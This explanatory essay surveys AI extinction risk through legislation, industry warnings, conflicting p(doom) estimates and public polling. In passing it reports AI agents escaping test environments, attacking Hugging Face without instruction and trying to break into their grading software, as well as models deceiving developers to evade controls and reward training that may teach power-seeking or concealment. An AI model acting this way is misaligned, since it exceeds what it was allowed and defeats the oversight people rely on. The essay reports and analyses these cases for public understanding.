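In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined "existential risk" as only the possibility of human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

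The act ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must give expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and must list even very unlikely threats. The act also ordered a strategy for meeting Americans' basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. Planners had to assume that much of the country's infrastructure had failed and that the armed forces could offer little help. Such a strategy could help survivors recover, the last of the three layers of defence against extinction.

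RAND researchers carried out the assessment for the government. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, but they expected the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall. Their summary of the worst consequences mentions human extinction for only two of the six hazards, nuclear war and large asteroids or comets.

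Although the act asked for an estimate of the total risk, Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. They thought the evidence was too thin, and that reducing such different hazards to one scale would hide more than it revealed. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, for example, ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They also had little confidence that anyone understood how a catastrophe might lead to extinction, but warned that this did not mean the probability was low.

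They expected AI mainly to worsen other dangers, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or by giving a nuclear commander a false warning of attack. They called the likelihood of an AI takeover within 100 years unknowable, and found "no compelling evidence" that one could occur within 30. In their view, accounts of how a vastly capable AI would cause a catastrophe were still philosophical thought exercises.

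This part of the assessment has quickly become dated. AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2024, some AI agents have acted maliciously without instructions to do so, and RAND's 2025 study could not rule out extinction caused by AI. These developments do not show that a takeover is likely within 30 years, but they are a reason to reassess the risk soon. The act requires a report only every ten years, an interval better suited to assessing volcanoes than AI, so the next one is not due until about 2033.

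### Counting harm in AI laws

Most AI laws avoid the subject of extinction by defining a harm that people can measure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of such a model will "materially contribute" to either of these results:

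- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
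- evades the control of its developer or user

Large developers must assess these risks. Every three months, they must normally send the state a summary of any assessment that concerns their internal use of frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, and that an amendment changed it to more than 50, as in California. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of California's bill also set it higher, at more than 100. The threshold is a drafting choice rather than a finding about where catastrophe begins. Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a clear global catastrophe involves 10 million deaths, about 200,000 times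 as many as an incident that just meets the current threshold by killing 51 people.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without using a death toll. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. Extinction would fit this definition, but so would much smaller harms. As adopted, the act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A code of practice published in 2025 names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers should assess.

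Companies and courts can check whether a countable threshold has been met. They can decide whether a cyberattack did $1 billion of damage, for example, without agreeing on a p(doom). A low threshold can also bring a dangerous model under scrutiny long before it could threaten everyone.

The drawback is that the law treats all harms above the threshold alike. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected death tolls are 1 and 80,000. Yet a developer might accept that the first risk is "foreseeable and material" and argue that the second is too speculative to count. The law also requires a single incident, which excludes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over many years. And no one could be fined after extinction, so the law has to rely on duties that apply beforehand.

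New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report smaller incidents, which could give analysts some of the data on near misses they now lack. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, these incidents include any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should make it harder for a company to play down dangers it knows about.

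### Measures aimed at superintelligence

Other proposals would stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in a November article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Supporters can reply that, to take effect in time, a ban has to cover some systems that are not yet superintelligent, but a broader list of traits would prohibit more useful products.

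The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Reason reports that Casar has named as a priority for the next Congress a narrower ban that covers only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Newsweek reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban.

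On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

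The warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but they do not establish how large the danger is. California's main unfair-competition law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm they fear is in the future. The case was less than a month old in early December, and there were no reports of a ruling.

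The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is much less restrictive, and its commitments are voluntary. Its name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

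These steps could reveal careless practices, but they do not limit how capable a system may become. The bill and the lawsuit would impose such limits but have not yet restricted anyone, whereas the companies have at least agreed to the accord, which has a timetable.

### Should policy address extinction as such?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. It argues that humanity would probably survive the other large dangers from AI, such as mass unemployment or AI-assisted attacks, but that a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to correct the mistake. The paper says many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and calls accepting such a chance "wholly inconsistent with how we manage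 other risks". Nuclear regulators, for example, demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

One proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the ban would rule out new training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. People could keep using existing models.

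Scher and colleagues admit that this would give up useful technology, end the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

Their comparison with nuclear power relies on the 10% figure, which is higher than many estimates. But even the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, which is still enough to justify serious precautions. It might not justify stopping development for decades, since in the earlier example a permanent halt was worthwhile only if the risk was above 1%.

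Opponents can also point out that nobody could tell whether such a policy had worked. If governments halted AI development and humanity survived, the halt might have saved everyone, or there might never have been any danger. A policy to limit damage from cyberattacks is easier to judge, because officials can count attacks before and after it takes effect. Narayanan and Kapoor want states to justify restrictions with evidence that people can examine, so this difference would give them another reason to prefer policies with measurable benefits.

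Willis and colleagues look for policies that reduce both present harms and distant dangers, so that people with different views can support them. This approach works well for pandemics, since better vaccines and hospitals save lives even if no disease ever threatens the species. It works less well for superintelligence, where the strongest precaution means giving up benefits now.

A halt may become harder to enforce while governments wait for more evidence. Scher and colleagues warn that inspectors may no longer be able to verify that everyone has stopped if AI begins to improve itself rapidly or if advanced chips spread too widely. They therefore suggest reaching an agreement in stages. For instance, tracking where the chips are would keep a later halt possible without committing any country to one.

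## How did extinction become central to the public argument about AI?

In 2014, the idea that AI might cause human extinction was familiar mainly to specialists and science-fiction readers, and few politicians would have discussed halting AI development. Over the next twelve years, people who took the idea seriously published a series of letters, statements and books. These publications differ considerably in their claims, and some of the best known do not mention extinction or indicate how likely it is.

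### From Hawking to the pause letter

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published between these two warnings, gave a detailed argument for them. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many AI researchers were unimpressed, and Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

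OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter about AI. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did more than 30,000 others. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "replace us", but its main text did not mention extinction.

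No major laboratory paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote in *Time* magazine that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now wants to slow AI development but still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers would not have known what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but applies less to laws, inspections and treaties, which take years to prepare and could have benefited from the extra time.

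### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

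The statement was short on purpose. According to the website techyes, some critics of the March letter had thought it exaggerated the danger, while others accepted the danger but disliked the remedy it proposed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said his group did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

This made the statement easy to sign, because someone who put the chance of extinction this century at one in a thousand could sign it alongside someone who thought extinction nearly certain within ten years. The statement is therefore good evidence that many leading researchers took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they thought it was.

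Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Other critics thought the statement would distract from harms AI was already causing, or suspected it was a sales pitch. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that some of the people building AI most aggressively had signed it. That November, 28 countries and the European Union warned in the Bletchley Declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but did not mention extinction.

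### A book and a call for prohibition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it directly. The system may therefore end up with goals that produced good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour in other situations. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People now make sweeteners that taste good and supply almost none. As in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, they expect that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would use the atoms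 in people's bodies for other purposes, and that nobody would be able to stop it. They therefore want an international ban.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the argument for extinction is a story that no observation short of the disaster itself could test. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so critics often accuse them of helping to cause the catastrophe. A commenter on their essay objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count, which is a fair objection because nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence before it exists. But an argument that relies on analogies needs some way to test them, and experiments on weaker systems can at least show whether training gives those systems unintended goals.

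On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Extinction came last in the preamble's list of concerns, after others such as lost jobs and freedoms. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The 2023 sentence had committed the company leaders who signed it to nothing. They did not sign the new statement, whose proposed prohibition would have stopped what their companies were trying to do.

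In July 2026, many AI company employees moved somewhat closer to the campaigners' position. More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

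*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) and the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quote much of Coxon's thread. He predicted that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology may kill everyone by 2030, and that executives who expressed fear in private chose milder words for the press. He said Anthropic understood the stakes but had joined the race because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

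Coxon's colleagues immediately confirmed his account of what people inside the companies believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Neither offered new evidence that the fear was justified.

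In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made similar claims before. He treats Hubinger's post as a threat in his headline, but Hubinger meant it as a warning. Still, a company owes the public an explanation if it keeps building something its own head of alignment thinks may well kill everyone.

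Coxon did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project to shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini also objected that Coxon proposed no legislation. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban, but in much less detail than a bill would require.

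Some of the criticism addressed claims he had not made. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake, but thought it too weak for the pressure it was under. In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly therefore seems to be an objection to racing itself rather than to any particular lapse.

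Critics also questioned his career. Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. But paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed about two months, and says some critics put it at six weeks. By any of these accounts, he had little time to observe Anthropic's conduct. He had also worked on pretraining, not safety. Both points make him a weaker witness to the company's conduct, but they matter less to his claim about what his colleagues believed, which Hubinger and the others supported. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early but kept his shares in OpenAI.

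### Why so many people listened

Coxon's opening post had over 115 million views by the next day and, by Klainerman's count, the thread had more than 170 million within days. Jan Leike's announcement of his similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was "in peril", drew about a million. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so these figures overstate the number of readers, but Coxon still reached far more people than Leike or Sharma.

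Events that summer had made Coxon's audience more receptive. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the software that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but people now had real examples of AI systems doing things their makers had not intended. *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) places Coxon's exit directly after these incidents.

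The warnings also came from more sources than before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Many Americans already disliked the industry because they blamed its data centres for rising electricity bills. Lichtenberg contrasts this with 2023, when Hinton had no public anger to draw on and had to persuade people on the merits of his warning.

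He also describes a less flattering mechanism, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, prefers the explanation that people had long believed AI might kill everyone and finally felt able to admit it. The quick replies from Coxon's colleagues fit Mowshowitz's account, since Hubinger and the others did not learn their opinions from a viral post. Both mechanisms could operate at once among the general public. An availability cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

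Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the danger "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill.

### Christiano and Amodei

Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI systems from people's judgements, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

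Christiano argues that AI may soon take over AI research and set off the kind of intelligence explosion that Good described. Developers also train their systems to maximize reward, which he thinks may teach a system to seek power or hide what it is doing whenever that raises its score. He expects people to lose control of any superintelligence built without more reliable alignment, and writes that "most people could die" as a result.

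Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented Christiano's statement as support for Coxon. The two largely agree, but the statement does not mention Coxon, and its percentages refer to loss of control, not extinction.

Christiano went further in a lecture in Toronto in November. He told his audience that for most of them the likeliest cause of death was an AI accident, as Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports. News stories about his views that month carried three different numbers:

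- about 10% for an AI takeover in the next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*
- perhaps 20% that within a year AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage
- something like a coin flip for a takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports the last two figures. The numbers are compatible because the 20% covers disasters milder than a takeover, and the coin flip assumes the most reckless way of building AI. None is an estimate of extinction. Wilkins asks why anyone who believes such things would sit on OpenAI's board, and Christiano's answer in September was that the company could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

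Amodei published his essay on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. In the essay he gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has been helping to build its successors much faster since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents will do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would count as a catastrophe under many laws, but it is very far from extinction.

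The essay proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training, so although he shared much of Coxon's diagnosis, he did not support the ban Coxon suggested.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself.

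### Eight estimates that cannot be averaged

Journalists covering these events often listed p(doom) figures side by side. The table lists what each speaker was estimating, with the original statement where it is known.

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | None stated | Post on X, September 2026 |
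| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | Interview cited by Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | News report cited by Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over or wipes people out, depending on the interview | Usually none; 30 years in one report | None stated | CNN, August 2026, and earlier interviews |
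| Dario Amodei | 25% (earlier 10–25%) | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | Axios conference, September 2025, and a 2023 podcast |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Annihilation" | None stated | None stated | Joe Rogan's podcast, 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | No number | Doom, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None stated | None stated | Post on X |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Doom | None stated | People build superintelligence | Interviews |

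Amodei's 25% shows how a figure's meaning can change when people repeat it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it covers loss of human control, severe job disruption and dangerous misuse. But *On AI Doom*, by newellstreet, lists it next to Musk's 20% for extinction, as if both were estimates of the same risk.

The seven numbers average 41%, using 10% for Hubinger and 15% for Hinton, or 32% without Yampolskiy. Neither average is the probability of any single event, because the speakers are estimating different things. Both averages also leave out LeCun, the least worried of the eight, because he declined to give a number.

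Even clearly defined estimates can be misleading when compared. Christiano's 15% over three years sounds far more alarming than Hubinger's 10% over ten, but the two men might hold almost the same belief. If Hubinger's risk were spread evenly, it would come to about 3.1% over three years (1 − 0.9<sup>0.3</sup>). If Christiano thinks a loss of control would kill everyone one time in five, his estimate of the chance of extinction over three years would be 15% × 0.2, or 3%.

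Williams's estimate needs a different adjustment. If he thought governments had an even chance of imposing regulation or a slowdown, and that this would reduce the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be (0.5 × 70%) + (0.5 × 10%), or 40%. Amodei (2026) makes a related objection to all such numbers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

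According to Axios, Hinton told CNN in August, just after giving his own estimate, that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess".

### Arguments that extinction is unlikely

Klainerman criticizes the idea of recursive self-improvement. He accepts that AI can already improve parts of itself. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training the language model it runs on, but people chose the goals and the tests. He compares recursive self-improvement to the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists have made many of the components, but nobody has assembled them into a living cell, because the components must keep one another going. He also doubts that a machine trained to raise a score could invent new concepts, since nobody can define a score that leads step by step to calculus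 or general relativity.

The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks, because biologists are trying to start from nonliving matter, while AI developers start from working systems and can add whatever those systems lack. Progress could become dangerously fast even if people still choose the goals. Amodei says the use of AI to develop AI has been the main cause of the acceleration since the summer, and Christiano reports that OpenAI predicts it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Both men work with companies that profit from such expectations, so their statements are not conclusive, but Klainerman can no longer treat the process as purely hypothetical.

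Part of his case is also out of date. He calls leaving theorem proving entirely to AI "still far from today's reality", but in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He could answer that proving a theorem is not the same as creating a new field, which is a stronger argument. It is less clear why this should reassure anyone about extinction, because the abilities on RAND's list, such as controlling physical systems and hiding one's actions, do not require a machine to invent anything as deep as calculus.

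Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, signed the pause letter of March 2023. But he told the news agency AFP that June that extinction did not much concern him for the moment because "the scenarios are not that concrete". He worried more that people would deploy unreliable systems too widely. In 2022 he had argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a claim that AI's later progress in mathematics and programming makes hard to defend. His objection that the extinction scenarios were not concrete has held up better. RAND has since described some concrete ones, but found that each would be extremely difficult to carry out.

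Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI could cause disasters such as attacks on power grids, but in *One resignation turned the embers* he puts the chance of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing". He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up some research while human organisations and the systems' own weaknesses hold back the rest. He concedes that people who predict an intelligence explosion have often forecast AI's abilities better than he has, but denies that this makes them right about what comes next. He also thinks many employees of the leading laboratories have lost touch with how others see the world.

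Lambert also finds some comfort in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were trying to complete a task that people had given them. A reader replied that the agents knew the attack was outside their instructions but continued, and that nobody had meant them to work together. The reader is right that AI can escape control without first improving itself. But breaking into a company's servers requires far less capability than killing everyone, and Lambert doubts that self-improvement will quickly make agents that capable.

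## What does the public believe about AI and extinction?

Few people outside the field follow these arguments closely, but pollsters have asked the public about AI and extinction since 2023. The share of Americans who appear worried ranges from about a quarter to more than three-quarters, largely because pollsters ask about different things.

### One question since 2023

The best evidence of a trend comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked American adults how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 respondents were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov, 2023). That November, the total was 43% of 1,989 respondents (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports that by the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36% of 1,110 respondents, although it was 49% among those who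 said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov found that concern rose again during 2025.

The first of these polls came 12 days after the open letter calling for a pause, so some of the early concern may have faded as the letter dropped out of the news.

Liberals and conservatives have also diverged since 2023, as liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity while conservatives' views have barely changed. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

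One possible reason is that people now associate AI with President Trump, who opposes slowing its development. In late 2024, before he returned to office, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. But liberals may also have reacted more strongly to AI's progress or its threat to jobs, and the causes can't be separated using these polls.

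The size of the partisan gap in concern about AI depends on the question. In a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politico asked specifically about the destruction of humanity in a poll taken a few days earlier, and the gap was much smaller. In that poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

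### Possible, worrying or likely

Several pollsters asked about extinction soon after the September 2026 warnings from people inside the AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 38% of American adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival".

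Quinnipiac's statement is much weaker than YouGov's, because a person can believe that some future system could threaten human survival without believing that AI will end the human race. Quinnipiac's total of 73% for all adults is well above even the 61% YouGov found among liberals that month, so the wording probably explains much of the difference, though the polls also used different samples.

The Politico poll, conducted online by the London firm Public First from 13 to 15 September, asked 2,064 American adults to choose among degrees of risk. Its margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that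 another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The latter headline overstates the result, because the majority includes people who saw only a moderate risk and may not be terrified.

Pollsters found a similar spread before the September warnings. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report of another YouGov survey, found that in August 2023 about three-quarters of voters in each party believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of voters agreed when a magazine asked in June 2026 whether extinction from AI was likely.

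| Poll | People surveyed | Belief or feeling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 | Registered voters | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
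| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | "Almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% |

Most people will agree that something could happen, but far fewer will call it likely. "Concerned" is harder to interpret because it depends on both how probable and how serious people think an outcome is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 can reasonably be very concerned, since everyone would die. Someone else may think extinction is likely but feel no concern because they expect it in a thousand years.

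Adding a condition to the question can also raise the figure. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects developers to use proper safeguards could agree and still think the actual danger is small.

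People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using the models to do harm. These results suggest that a machine escaping human control, the subject of most of the recent warnings, is not what most people fear most. The 52% may still take extinction seriously, because someone could use AI to make a deadly virus.

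All these polls covered Americans. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings, though about AI's effects in general. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether the end of all human life through AI was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). A person who thinks extinction could happen but probably won't might choose either answer, so the results are not comparable with American answers about what is likely.

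### A belief that changes few priorities

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, only about 2% did both. Most of the 6% did not think extinction likely, and presumably ranked AI high for other reasons, such as jobs.

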